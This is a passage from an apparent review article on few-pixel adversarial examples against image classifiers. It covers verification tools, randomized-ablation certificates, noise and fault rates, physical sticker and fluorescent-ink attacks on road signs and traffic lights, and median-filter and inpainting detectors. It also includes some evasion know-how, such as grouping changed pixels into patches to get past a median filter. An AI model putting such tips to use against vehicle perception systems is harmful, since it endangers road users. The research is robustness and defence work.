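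For greyscale pictures of any size, each pixel's change can be written as a fraction of the furthest that pixel could move in that direction. The smallest convex region containing all the allowed few-pixel changes is the set of changes whose fractions add up to no more than the number of pixels allowed. A linear function has the same minimum over this region as over the few-pixel changes themselves, so subtracting the largest drops that individual pixels can cause gives its exact minimum. The bound is loose because a linear function replaces the network.

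Deng, He and colleagues (2026) have taken exact verification furthest in *FocusBranch*. Their program can start from a broad statement and split it only where the proof fails. For instance, it may try to prove that the class stays the same if pixel 7 changes along with any four others. One such proof covers 15.5 billion sets of five pixels. If the proof fails, the program specifies another changed pixel and tries each resulting case. It can also split with covering designs, and it uses samples to predict which plan will be fastest for each picture.

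The researchers tested 13 networks, mostly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They first removed every picture that the network misclassified and every picture for which a search had already found a small enough change. The table shows how many of the remaining cases each program proved, usually with a limit of 30 minutes per picture. The comparison program is a version of CoVerD that uses the limit on changed pixels.

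| Pixels allowed | Cases to prove | FocusBranch | Improved CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD proved 100 of the 740 cases at five pixels. When FocusBranch succeeded at five pixels, it took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

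These figures give both a lower and an upper limit on robust accuracy, whereas a search alone would have given only the upper limit. The five-pixel test covered 11 networks with 100 pictures each. FocusBranch proved 641 of the 1,100 pictures safe, and 360 were misclassified or had a known successful change, which leaves 99 undecided. Average robust accuracy at five pixels was therefore between 58 and 67 per cent. At six pixels, it was between 33 and 59 per cent.

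The networks were small, and five of them had been trained to resist few-pixel changes. The only CIFAR-10 network had 4,852 neurons, and Deng and colleagues tested it on ten pictures with three changed pixels. FocusBranch proved four of the five cases that were left to prove. Colour makes the proofs harder because three pixels contain nine values that can change. None of these tests covers a network for ImageNet or traffic lights.

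All these programs prove that no wrong class can get the highest score, which for ten classes means comparing the original class with nine others. To rule out one target class, it is enough to prove that the original class always scores higher than the target, so a tester could skip the other eight comparisons. This should allow proofs for more pixels, although Deng and colleagues report no such test.

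### Voting on incomplete pictures

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) changes the classifier to make proofs easier. The system makes many copies of a picture, keeps k randomly chosen pixels in each and blanks out the rest. A network classifies every copy, and the system outputs the most common class.

Suppose someone changes r of the d pixels. A copy is affected only if it keeps at least one of them. The probability of that is

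D = 1 − C(d − r, k) ÷ C(d, k),

which is 1 minus the share of selections that avoid all the changed pixels. For an MNIST digit with d = 784, k = 45 and r = 8, D is about 0.38. However cleverly someone chooses the eight pixels and their new values, 62 per cent of the copies stay exactly as they were.

Each class's share of the votes can therefore rise or fall by at most D. If the top class has a share p, it keeps at least p − D, and any other class reaches at most 1 − p + D. The top class is certain to win if

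p > 0.5 + D.

For eight changed pixels, it needs a share above about 0.88. The table gives the figures for other numbers, again with k = 45.

| Changed pixels | D | Share the top class needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.51 | no share is enough |

Keeping fewer pixels lowers D. With k = 20, the share needed to certify against eight changed pixels falls to 0.69, but the network then has to recognise a digit from 20 of its 784 pixels. There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so the system estimates the shares from a random sample, and the certificate holds only with high probability.

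Levine and Feizi's median certificate was 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. A method published at about the same time by Lee and colleagues, which uses random noise instead of blanking, certified 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. Real searches needed to change many more pixels than the certificates guaranteed. On MNIST, the voting system withstood changes of up to 31 pixels in the median case, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence, but lost about 2.3 percentage points of accuracy.

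Unlike exact verification, this approach works on ImageNet, because the calculation of D doesn't depend on the network's size or design. However, the certificate applies only to the voting system and doesn't guarantee how an existing network, such as the one for traffic lights, behaves when it classifies whole pictures. The system also has to run its network many times to classify a single picture.

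### A certificate for one target class

The condition p > 0.5 + D allows for the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to a single rival. A tester who cares about only one wrong class can use that class's actual share. If the top class has a share p and the target a share q, the target cannot win as long as

p − q > 2D,

because the top class loses at most D and the target gains at most D.

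Take a small picture of a red light, 28 by 28 pixels, again with k = 45. Suppose 80 per cent of the copies are classified as "red", 19 per cent as "no light" and 1 per cent as "green". With eight changed pixels, the general test fails because 0.80 is below 0.88. "Red" could fall to 0.42 while "no light" rises to 0.57. But the gap between "red" and "green" is 0.79, which is larger than 2D, or 0.76. "Green" can rise to at most 0.39, which is still below 0.42, so no change of eight pixels can make the system output "green".

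For the same picture, the general test certifies six pixels and the targeted test eight. The targeted test helps most when the target gets almost no votes. If "green" had 19 per cent of the votes and "no light" 1 per cent, the gap would be only 0.61, and the targeted test would also certify only six pixels.

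## What counts as a low number, and does it make chance errors likely?

Whether three changed pixels is a low number depends on what it is compared with. One comparison is with the number of pixels that would have to change before people also changed their answer. Another is with the size of the picture, which limits how far apart the classes could be, even in pictures of random dots. Neither comparison shows how often a random fault would cause the error that a search has to look for.

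### How many pixels change a person's answer?

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to change people's answers by editing as few pixels of an MNIST digit as possible. For each of 100 random test digits, their program did the following:

1. It made shifted, rotated, slanted and resized copies of training digits from the other classes, and found the copy that differed from the test digit in the fewest pixels.
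2. It kept only the pixels where the two differed by more than half the range from black to white, and sorted these pixels into clusters.
3. It copied different combinations of clusters into the test digit. A generative network, which estimates how plausible a picture is for a given class, helped to choose the most convincing result.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of edited and untouched digits. For 55 of the 100 edited digits, at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label. These 55 edits changed a mean of 25.9 pixels (3.3 per cent of the picture) and a median of 25. One edit turned a "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels.

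The average is only a rough guide to the human limit. Better edits might change fewer pixels, but the average leaves out the 45 digits for which the edits failed, and those digits probably need more pixels changed.

The program aimed for whichever other digit was closest, so the fairest comparison is with an untargeted search. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted search changed an average of 8.5 pixels on MNIST, which is low by this standard because it is about a third of the number needed to change people's answers.

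A high number isn't always good, though. If a network kept its label no matter which 25 pixels changed, it would be wrong about many of the edited digits. The table shows how several networks handled both kinds of change. ABS, Binary-ABS and L0-Sparse are special defences, and the last two networks learned from adversarial examples.

| Network | Still correct after a search with 25 pixels | Agrees with people on digits they relabelled |
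|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% |
| L0-Sparse | 45% | 38% |
| Trained against L2 changes | 40% | 27% |
| Trained against L-infinity changes | 0% | 56% |

The search fooled the undefended network every time, but that network agreed with people most often when an edit changed the digit's meaning. The other networks often kept the old label when people did not. The trade-off between resisting the search and agreeing with people isn't strict, since the network trained against L-infinity changes agreed with people less often than the undefended one on the edits and resisted the search no better. The resistance figures are probably too high, because the search was Pointwise, the slow label-only method.

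The trade-off arises because 25 scattered specks and a 25-pixel pen stroke are equal changes under L0. People can read a digit through the specks, but the stroke may turn it into another digit. No limit on the number of changed pixels can allow the specks and exclude the stroke. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to construct a distance that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes as it is to construct a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a distance could classify a picture by finding the nearest labelled example.

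Their test covered only digits. For traffic lights, the human limit must depend on how large the light is in the picture. Darkening the red lamp and lighting the green one changes about 57 pixels if each lamp is six pixels across, but only about six if each is two pixels across. Three pixels is therefore a low number for a nearby light, but for a distant one it might be half the number needed to change a person's answer.

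### How far apart would classes be in random pictures?

Suppose each of a picture's n pixels takes its colour at random, independently of the others, and a classifier outputs class t for a share p of such pictures. McDiarmid's inequality then gives an upper limit on the average distance to t.

Let f(x) be the targeted distance D(x, t), and let a be its average over all pictures. Changing one pixel changes f by at most 1. For any such function, McDiarmid's inequality, in the form used by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, gives

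probability that f(x) ≤ a − b is at most e^(−2b²/n).

Now set b equal to a. The distance is zero only for pictures that already have output t, and their share is p. So p is at most e^(−2a²/n), which rearranges to

a ≤ √(n × ln(1/p) ÷ 2).

| Pictures | Pixels (n) | Share of the class (p) | Largest possible average distance | Share of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1/10 | 30 pixels | 3.8% |
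| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1/10 | 34 pixels | 3.4% |
| Traffic lights | 12,544 | 1/3 | 83 pixels | 0.7% |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1/1,000 | 416 pixels | 0.8% |

The limit grows with the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of pixels only doubles the limit. It depends much less on p. Even if the network output "green" for only one random traffic-light picture in a million, the average distance to "green" would be at most 294 pixels.

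The derivation doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the limit applies to a perfect classifier too. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same kind of argument to errors by letting t stand for all the pictures a classifier gets wrong. If a classifier misclassified 1 per cent of random pictures the size of the traffic-light ones, the average distance from a random picture to the nearest misclassified one would be at most 170 pixels.

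These averages include pictures that already have output t, while the targeted traffic-light search left such pictures out. Leaving them out raises the limit for traffic lights from 83 to about 125 pixels. The measured average of 3.23 is far below that, and picture size alone doesn't force it to be so low. For example, suppose every pixel is black or white at random, and a classifier outputs "bright" if more than half of the pixels are white. On average, about 45 pixels must then change to make a picture that is not "bright" become "bright".

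### Why real pictures can be further apart

Pixels in real pictures are not independent. If one pixel shows blue sky, its neighbours probably do too. In an extreme case, every picture is either all black or all white. With the same "bright" classifier as before, a black picture of 12,544 pixels is then 6,273 pixels away from "bright". The formula for independent pixels would have put the average distance, including the white pictures, at no more than 66.

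Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allow for such dependence with a number U. It compares how densely a class's pictures crowd together, at their densest point, with an even spread over all possible pictures. If the classifier assigns the class to no more than half of all possible pictures, then at least this share of the class's pictures are either misclassified already or at most k changes from an error:

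1 − 2U × e^(−k²/n).

For evenly spread pictures, U is 1, and with n = 12,544 and k = 250 the formula covers 98.6 per cent of the pictures. But if each pixel in a class of greyscale pictures used only half of its possible range, U could be as large as 2 to the power of n, and the formula would guarantee nothing until k reached about 83 per cent of the pixels. If real pictures fill no volume within the space of possible pictures, as Shafahi and colleagues think possible, U is infinite.

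They also tested whether larger pictures are easier to fool, by enlarging MNIST digits so that each pixel became a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool, as measured by L2. But the researchers proved that enlargement doesn't make the task itself more fragile, so the training was responsible. Enlargement doesn't make the task more fragile under L0 either. If each pixel becomes a block of nine, a classifier can take the middle value of each block and classify the resulting picture as before. An attacker must then change five pixels for each one in the original picture, while the square root of n only triples.

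The complexity of the pictures seems to matter more than their size. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, but networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the measure of distance, on what the attacker may do and on the distribution of the pictures, which nobody knows exactly for real photographs.

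Shamir and colleagues raise another objection to this kind of argument. The real pictures of a class may be a tiny fraction of the inputs the network assigns to that class. If those pictures all lie in the middle of the class's region, far from any boundary, a theorem about typical points of the whole region doesn't explain why they are easy to alter.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used real pictures to estimate how much fragility is unavoidable in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They looked for a set of pictures that a classifier could get wrong while having as few other pictures as possible close to the set. On CIFAR-10 they found a set containing 14 per cent of the test pictures, with only 29 per cent in the set or within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 of it. A well-known robust network with a similar error rate, 13 per cent, failed on 53 per cent of pictures when a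 search could change each picture by up to that distance. The corresponding figures on MNIST were much closer, at 8 and 11 per cent.

So the arrangement of the CIFAR-10 pictures didn't by itself force the network to be so fragile. But the estimate shows only that a better set of errors exists, and training may never produce a classifier that has it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also argues that such estimates are unrealistic because they ignore the pictures' labels. Mahloujifar and colleagues measured only L2 and L-infinity distances, not the number of changed pixels, so how much fragility to few-pixel changes is unavoidable remains unknown.

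### How often would a random fault hit the right pixel?

Suppose that exactly one change to one pixel makes the classifier label a picture of a red light "green". A random fault sets one of the 12,544 pixels to one of the eight extreme colours, so there are 100,352 possible faults. The targeted distance is 1, the lowest possible. Someone who can choose the pixel and its colour can cause the error every time, but only about one random fault in 100,000 causes it.

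The distance doesn't measure how many changes work. If 1,000 of the possible single-pixel faults changed the light's label to "green", the distance would still be 1, but a random single-pixel fault would cause the error about once in 100 tries. If the error instead required three particular pixels in three particular colours, a random three-pixel fault would cause it about once in 168 trillion tries.

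The true rate for the traffic-light network is probably well above one in 100,000 for some pictures. Wicker and colleagues' search often found a one-pixel change within eight simulations. That would be very unlikely if only one of the 25,088 possible changes to black or white worked, even for a search that favours pixels near keypoints. They did not test random faults, so how much higher the rate is remains unknown.

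Kotyan and Vargas found a successful one-pixel change for 24 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures on one network. If only one of the 8,192 extreme changes worked for each of those pictures, a random fault would cause an error about once in 34,000 tries.

Random changes to many pixels at once reduce accuracy far more. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested networks with impulse noise, which sets values at random positions to the minimum or maximum. A standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 95 per cent accuracy to an average of 53 per cent over five strengths of noise. An ImageNet network fell from 76 to 38 per cent.

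An ordinary MNIST network was more robust. Pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, lowered its accuracy from 99.2 to 81.4 per cent when applied to a fifth of the pixels. This was about 157 pixels per digit, although many would already have been black. Carlini and Wagner's search needed to change 8.5 chosen pixels on average to fool a similar network.

### Do nearby errors go with errors in noise?

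Ford and colleagues argue that nearby errors and errors in random noise are two signs of the same weakness. If they are right, a small distance to the nearest error would also suggest that chance errors are more likely. Their argument concerns Gaussian noise, which shifts every value in the picture by a random, usually small amount.

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, μ the error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The L2 distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

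d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

If σ = 0.1 and 1 per cent of noisy pictures are misclassified, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 from the original. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 from the original, because small shifts to 3,072 values add up. The nearest error is therefore 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is.

Real boundaries are not flat, but for most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures tested, the nearest error found by a search was about as far away as the formula predicts. A related theorem, which holds for boundaries of any shape, puts an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy picture to the nearest error. It does not limit the distance from the original picture.

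The link is much weaker for changes to a few pixels. Consider a picture whose 3,072 values are all 0, and two networks with flat boundaries and a margin of 1. In network A, raising any value from 0 to 1 lowers the margin by 0.0776. In network B, only one value has any effect, and raising it to 1 lowers the margin by slightly more than 1. A random fault sets one value to either 0 or 1.

| | Network A | Network B |
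|---|---|---|
| Fewest values that must change | 13 | 1 |
| L2 distance to the nearest error | 0.23 | about 1 |
| Errors in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 | 1% | almost never |
| Errors from one random fault | never | 1 in 6,144 |

Network B can be fooled by changing fewer values than network A, but Gaussian noise rarely causes B to make errors. Network A does make errors in Gaussian noise, even though no single fault can fool it. The number of values that must change to fool a network therefore doesn't predict its error rate in Gaussian noise, even when the flat-boundary formula is exact.

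Large changes to single pixels also make the assumption of a flat boundary less plausible. If the boundary were flat, the gradient would predict the effects of these changes exactly, but it did not in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

Training a network on one kind of noise can also make it more accurate on another. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with Gaussian noise, which raised accuracy on pictures with impulse noise from 53 per cent to between 82 and 85 per cent. Adversarial training raised it to 69 per cent. On ImageNet, Gaussian training raised accuracy on impulse noise from 38 to 66 per cent, but only from 35 to 38 per cent when the noisy pictures had been saved as compressed files. None of these tests measured how few pixels a search would need to change.

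On MNIST, the link between small adversarial changes and chance errors failed even when the changes were not measured by counting pixels. A network trained to resist small L-infinity changes was only 27.5 per cent accurate under pepper noise, compared with 81.4 per cent for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the trained network's decision boundary being far from flat.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, also found that ordinary test errors differ from errors found by search. They used an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, where people also find the pictures difficult. Searches found errors almost everywhere, including obvious mistakes. When the searches could use only pictures of the kind the task produces, the number of errors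 fell by 90 per cent, so most of the errors found by search were in pictures the task would never have produced.

### From distances to a failure rate

To estimate how often a classifier will fail in use, a tester needs to know how often each kind of picture occurs. Reliability engineers call this the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine it with tests of small regions, or cells, of the space of possible pictures:

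failure rate = sum over all cells of (share of inputs in the cell × error rate in the cell).

Xiaowei Huang worked on both this method and the traffic-light study. The researchers make each cell small enough that all its pictures should have the same true label. They use a set of sample pictures to estimate the share of inputs that fall in each cell, and they test random points in the cell to estimate its error rate. For traffic lights, a tester could count red-to-green errors separately.

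A simple example has only two regions. Suppose a network outputs "green" for 1 per cent of undamaged pictures of red lights. For each of the others, exactly one single-pixel change makes the network output "green". In use, 98 per cent of the pictures are undamaged and 2 per cent have a single random faulty pixel. The table shows the results for this case and for one where heavy noise replaces the faulty pixels.

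| The other 2% of pictures | Error rate in those pictures | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One random faulty pixel | 1.001% | 1.00002% |
| Heavy noise | 40% | 1.78% |

The faulty pixels add about one error in 5 million pictures. If changing a better network's answer took ten altered pixels instead of one, but the network still misread 1 per cent of the undamaged lights, its failure rate would be almost the same. The heavy noise causes 45 per cent of all errors, although it affects only one picture in 50.

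The results from Zhao and colleagues show how much the weighting can matter. Their first example used points in a square instead of pictures.

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average error rate of the cells | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On MNIST, weighting by frequency of use cut the average by about two-thirds, because the cells with many errors came up less often. But it raised the average for the points in a square, because errors there were concentrated where inputs were common.

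The estimates for pictures are rough. A grid over all possible pictures would have far too many cells, so the researchers compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most common cells. They also assumed that the data sets represented real use and that all inputs within a cell were equally likely. If a cell contained no labelled example, they used the network's own majority answer as the true label.

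These estimates don't cover random pixel faults either. The researchers tested only pictures within a small L-infinity distance of one another, and a pixel that jumps from black to white changes by far more than that. To include such faults, a tester would have to add damaged pictures to the profile and measure the fraction the network gets wrong.

An average distance cannot replace that information. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, "global robustness" means the average distance within which a test picture is safe, measured as a number of pixels rather than a failure rate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, propose searching for adversarial examples that are fairly likely to occur in use. They argue that a search that ignores the profile may spend most of its effort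 on errors users would hardly ever meet, so fixing them would do little for reliability.

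## What does a low number say about classifiers in use?

Wicker and colleagues call the distances to "green" in their traffic-light results worryingly low. They want engineers to make neural networks more resistant to small pixel changes before using them in safety-critical tasks.

This reading applies even if nobody attacks the car. A person sees the same red light before and after the change, so a network that switches to "green" must be relying partly on something other than the lamp. Other harmless differences could also change its answer, and a test on ordinary pictures may not reveal them.

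The researchers cautioned that a vehicle's controller would also use other sensors. How much these help depends on the error. Radar and lidar, which measure distances with radio waves and laser light, can confirm that an obstacle is there, but they can't distinguish a red lamp from a green one. The controller can check a false "green" only against other cameras, other frames of the same video or the behaviour of other traffic.

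### An input pixel is not a camera pixel

The search changes the 112-by-112-pixel picture that enters the network. A camera records many more pixels, and software then shrinks the picture and often compresses it.

Suppose the camera's picture is 1,120 pixels on each side, and the software averages each block of 10 by 10 camera pixels into one input pixel. Turning one camera pixel from black to white then raises the input pixel's value by only 1% of its range, or less than three steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For the input pixel to be fully white, all 100 camera pixels must be white. Some programs instead copy one camera pixel from each block and ignore the rest. Changing a single camera pixel then has its full effect, but only if the program copies that pixel.

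A mark on a real object also has to line up with the pixel grid. If a white speck the size of one input pixel falls where four input pixels meet, it covers a quarter of each. On a black background, the network receives four dark grey pixels instead of one white one, and the search never tested that change.

JPEG compression blurs the change further. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. One white pixel in a black block contributes to all 64 patterns, with a typical strength of 255 ÷ 8, or about 32. At a quality setting of 50 out of 100, the standard rounding steps for brightness range from 10 for one coarse pattern to 121 for one fine pattern. A strength of 32 becomes 30 with a step of 10, and 0 with a step of 121. The pixel becomes a dimmer speck with faint ripples around it. The change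 looks weaker, but the L0 distance may have risen from 1 to as many as 64.

Relying on compression as a defence would be risky. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which very heavy JPEG compression undid at most 30 per cent of successful changes, though those changes were faint and spread over the whole picture. In *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018) consider compression unsuitable against few-pixel changes.

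A small sticker on the street can also cause a one-pixel change at the input. If a lamp 30 centimetres wide is six input pixels across, each pixel covers a square of 5 by 5 centimetres, about the size of such a sticker. When the car has halved its distance to the lamp, the same sticker covers four pixels. The sticker therefore matches a single pixel at only one distance, and to be useful to an attacker it would have to keep working as it covers more pixels.

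### Would an attacker use so few pixels?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers have reason to keep their changes small. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down. With a traffic light, they could cover the red lamp or put up a false green one.

An attacker has reason to make a change to a road sign look innocent, because a covered sign soon attracts attention, while a subtler change may stay in place for weeks. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) explains that a well-known attack follows this logic by using black and white stickers that resemble graffiti. But a low L0 distance doesn't make a change look innocent. The searches tend to produce isolated bright specks, which might attract more notice than a large patch of dirt.

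Attackers who don't limit the number of pixels they change have many options. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) tested a road sign painted with fluorescent ink and lit by an ultraviolet lamp 2 metres away. Researchers filmed the sign from a car on a closed road and sent the video to a computer that simulated sign recognition, so they did not test the car's own system. In dim light of 200 lux, one network misread the sign in every frame, and at 3,000 lux it did so in 84 per cent. Full daylight is much brighter, so these results mainly concern dusk and night.

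Small changes are a more realistic threat to medical images. These go from the scanner to the classifier as files, so someone with access to a file can change exactly one pixel without relying on a camera to capture the change. A fraudster may also need the image to look normal, because a doctor may check it. Morshed and colleagues cite research in which changing a single pixel altered a diagnosis, along with similar work on traffic signs and face recognition. But anyone who can edit the file may find it simpler to replace the image with another patient's.

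Morshed and colleagues also write in their review that one-pixel attacks can "reliably" cause confident errors. That is too strong as a general statement, since most of Su and colleagues' one-pixel searches on the original CIFAR-10 pictures failed. Morshed and colleagues themselves find that the field relies too heavily on toy benchmarks and on too narrow a range of data.

The objection about attackers is strong against claims that criminals are likely to use the few-pixel search. It is weaker against using the search as a test, because a tester wants to know how the network responds to small differences, whatever causes them. The distance doesn't measure how often such an error would happen by chance.

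### Does the change survive a moving camera?

Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that altered pictures pose little danger to vehicles in practice, because the changes stop working when the camera's distance or angle changes. To refute this, Wicker and colleagues photographed traffic lights in Oxford and used their search to alter the pictures until YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, got the lights wrong. They printed one altered picture and photographed it from several angles and at several scales. YOLO labelled the lights as ovens, television screens or microwaves, and in one case as a pizza. It still recognised traffic lights in comparison photographs.

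The test answers the claim that such changes never survive a camera. It also goes some way towards answering the objection about resizing, since the change passed through a printer, a lens and a second round of processing. But the test was small:

- Only one altered picture was involved, and the paper gives neither the number of photographs nor a success rate.
- Any wrong label counted as a success. Nobody tried to make a red light look green.
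- YOLO is a different network from the one in the traffic-light search, so the average of 3.23 has no printed counterpart.
- The print was flat and fixed the whole scene, including the background. Around a real light, the background shifts as the car approaches.

Wicker and colleagues attribute the result to SIFT, which finds the same keypoints when a picture is rotated or resized. This explanation is incomplete because SIFT only helps select which pixels to try, and the network's response to those pixels can still vary with the picture's size and angle.

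Later studies of altered road signs used more systematic tests, though none of those described here limited the change to a few pixels. For *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers took 18 daylight photographs of printed signs in each category. They varied the distance (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and the angle (straight on and 15 degrees to either side). The signs were printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones, which limits what the distances mean for a road. In *DARTS* (2018), researchers mounted altered signs on a pole and drove past with a camera. Their measure of success was

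number of frames in which the system misclassified the sign ÷ number of frames in which it detected the sign.

A similar test of the traffic-light change would need many altered lights, a count of frames for each distance, and a separate figure for "green".

### What happened with cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that its altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. It is unclear how general such results are.

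Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each attack uses stickers to stop a car from recognising a sign. The cars' own networks were secret, so the researchers designed the stickers on two public networks and tested whether they also worked on the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public network. The researchers tried each combination three times, driving at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park in bright sun.

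Two of the 30 combinations worked in every run, and the rest never worked. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers, where the attacks had also been transferred from one network to another. Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. Each combination was run only three times, and an attack that worked 60 per cent of the time would still fail all three runs about one time in 16, so the overall pattern is much more reliable than the result for any one combination.

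The researchers also found that three of the four cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. The three cars still responded to the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a false sign only has to work once.

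Suppose there are ten independent moments. An attack that hides the sign must work at all ten, so a 90 per cent chance at each moment gives it a 35 per cent chance overall (0.9¹⁰). An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, so even a 10 per cent chance at each moment gives it a 65 per cent chance overall (1 − 0.9¹⁰). When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from published figures of roughly 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less.

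Memory can't explain all the failures, because the six combinations tried on the one car without it failed too. The stickers probably also transferred poorly from the public networks to the cars.

A traffic light changes, so a car can't rely on remembering its colour until it has passed. If the controller acted on a single frame, one false "green" would be enough to mislead it, as with a false sign. If it required "green" in many frames in a row, the attack would have to succeed in all of them, as with a hidden sign. An engineer can therefore make the same classifier much safer, or less safe, by changing how many frames the controller requires, without changing the classifier's targeted distance.

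The study tested the cars with stickers far larger than a few pixels, designed without access to the cars' networks. A few specks designed the same way are unlikely to do better. The study doesn't show how well the cars would resist attacks designed with access to their networks.

### Filtering out the specks

A search for few-pixel changes usually pushes each changed pixel to an extreme value, which gives these changes a weakness that spread-out changes lack. Zuo and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of the changed pixels had very high or very low values by the end of a targeted search on CIFAR-10.

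A median filter exploits this by replacing each pixel with the middle value of those in a small window around it. In a 3 by 3 window, the middle value is the fifth highest of the nine. A single white pixel on a grey wall has the highest value in its window, so the filter replaces it with grey. Up to four white pixels in one window disappear in the same way.

Xu and colleagues tried this on pictures altered by Carlini and Wagner's targeted search. They used 100 pictures per test set and two targets for each picture: the next class on the list and the least likely class. The network misclassified all the altered pictures before filtering. The table shows the percentage it classified correctly after filtering, and how the filter changed its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

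| Test set | Window | Altered towards next class | Altered towards least likely class | Ordinary pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 67 | 59 | 99.43, 98.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 | 88 | 85 | 94.84, 89.29 |
| ImageNet | 2 × 2 | 85 | 85 | 69.70, 65.40 |

The filter worked less well on MNIST, perhaps because the search had changed about 5 or 6 per cent of the pixels there, against about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10. When changed pixels are packed more densely, several of them fall in the same window more often. Rounding the colours to fewer levels, which barely changes extreme values, was much less effective. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 16 levels per channel restored the right answer for only 7 and 10 per cent of the altered pictures.

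The filter lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures by four to six percentage points. The drop could be larger for traffic lights. A lit lamp two pixels across covers at most four of the nine pixels in any 3 by 3 window, so the filter would erase it against a dark background.

In these tests, the attacker didn't know about the filter. An attacker who did could group the changed pixels together. If a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels lies on a grey wall, the filter removes only its four corners and leaves a white cross of five pixels. Patches of that size were very effective in Zhong and Liu's tests, which used no filter.

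### Detecting altered pictures

A system can also use filtering to detect altered pictures, by comparing the network's outputs before and after filtering and raising an alarm if they differ too much. Xu and colleagues combined several filters this way and detected 98 per cent of altered pictures on MNIST and 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms for about 5 per cent of ordinary pictures. The detection rates cover eleven attacks, most of which were not few-pixel searches. According to Zuo and colleagues, a later study adapted its attack to this kind of detector and evaded it every time.

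Zuo and colleagues built a detector specifically for few-pixel changes. It works as follows:

1. The program marks pixels with a very high or very low value in at least one colour channel, but ignores pixels that are bright in all three, since these often belong to the sky.
2. It removes large connected regions from the marked set, because changed pixels are usually scattered.
3. It fills in the remaining marked pixels from their surroundings, much as photo software repairs a scratch.
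4. A small neural network compares the original picture with the repaired one and decides whether someone has altered it.

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 97.1 per cent of pictures altered by Carlini and Wagner's search, with false alarms for 5.5 per cent of ordinary pictures. It caught 99.7 per cent of those altered by JSMA, with no false alarms among 1,000 ordinary pictures. The repair restored the right label for 87.3 per cent of the Carlini and Wagner pictures and 96.1 per cent of the JSMA pictures. It also reduced accuracy from 100 to 95.6 per cent on ordinary pictures that the network had classified correctly.

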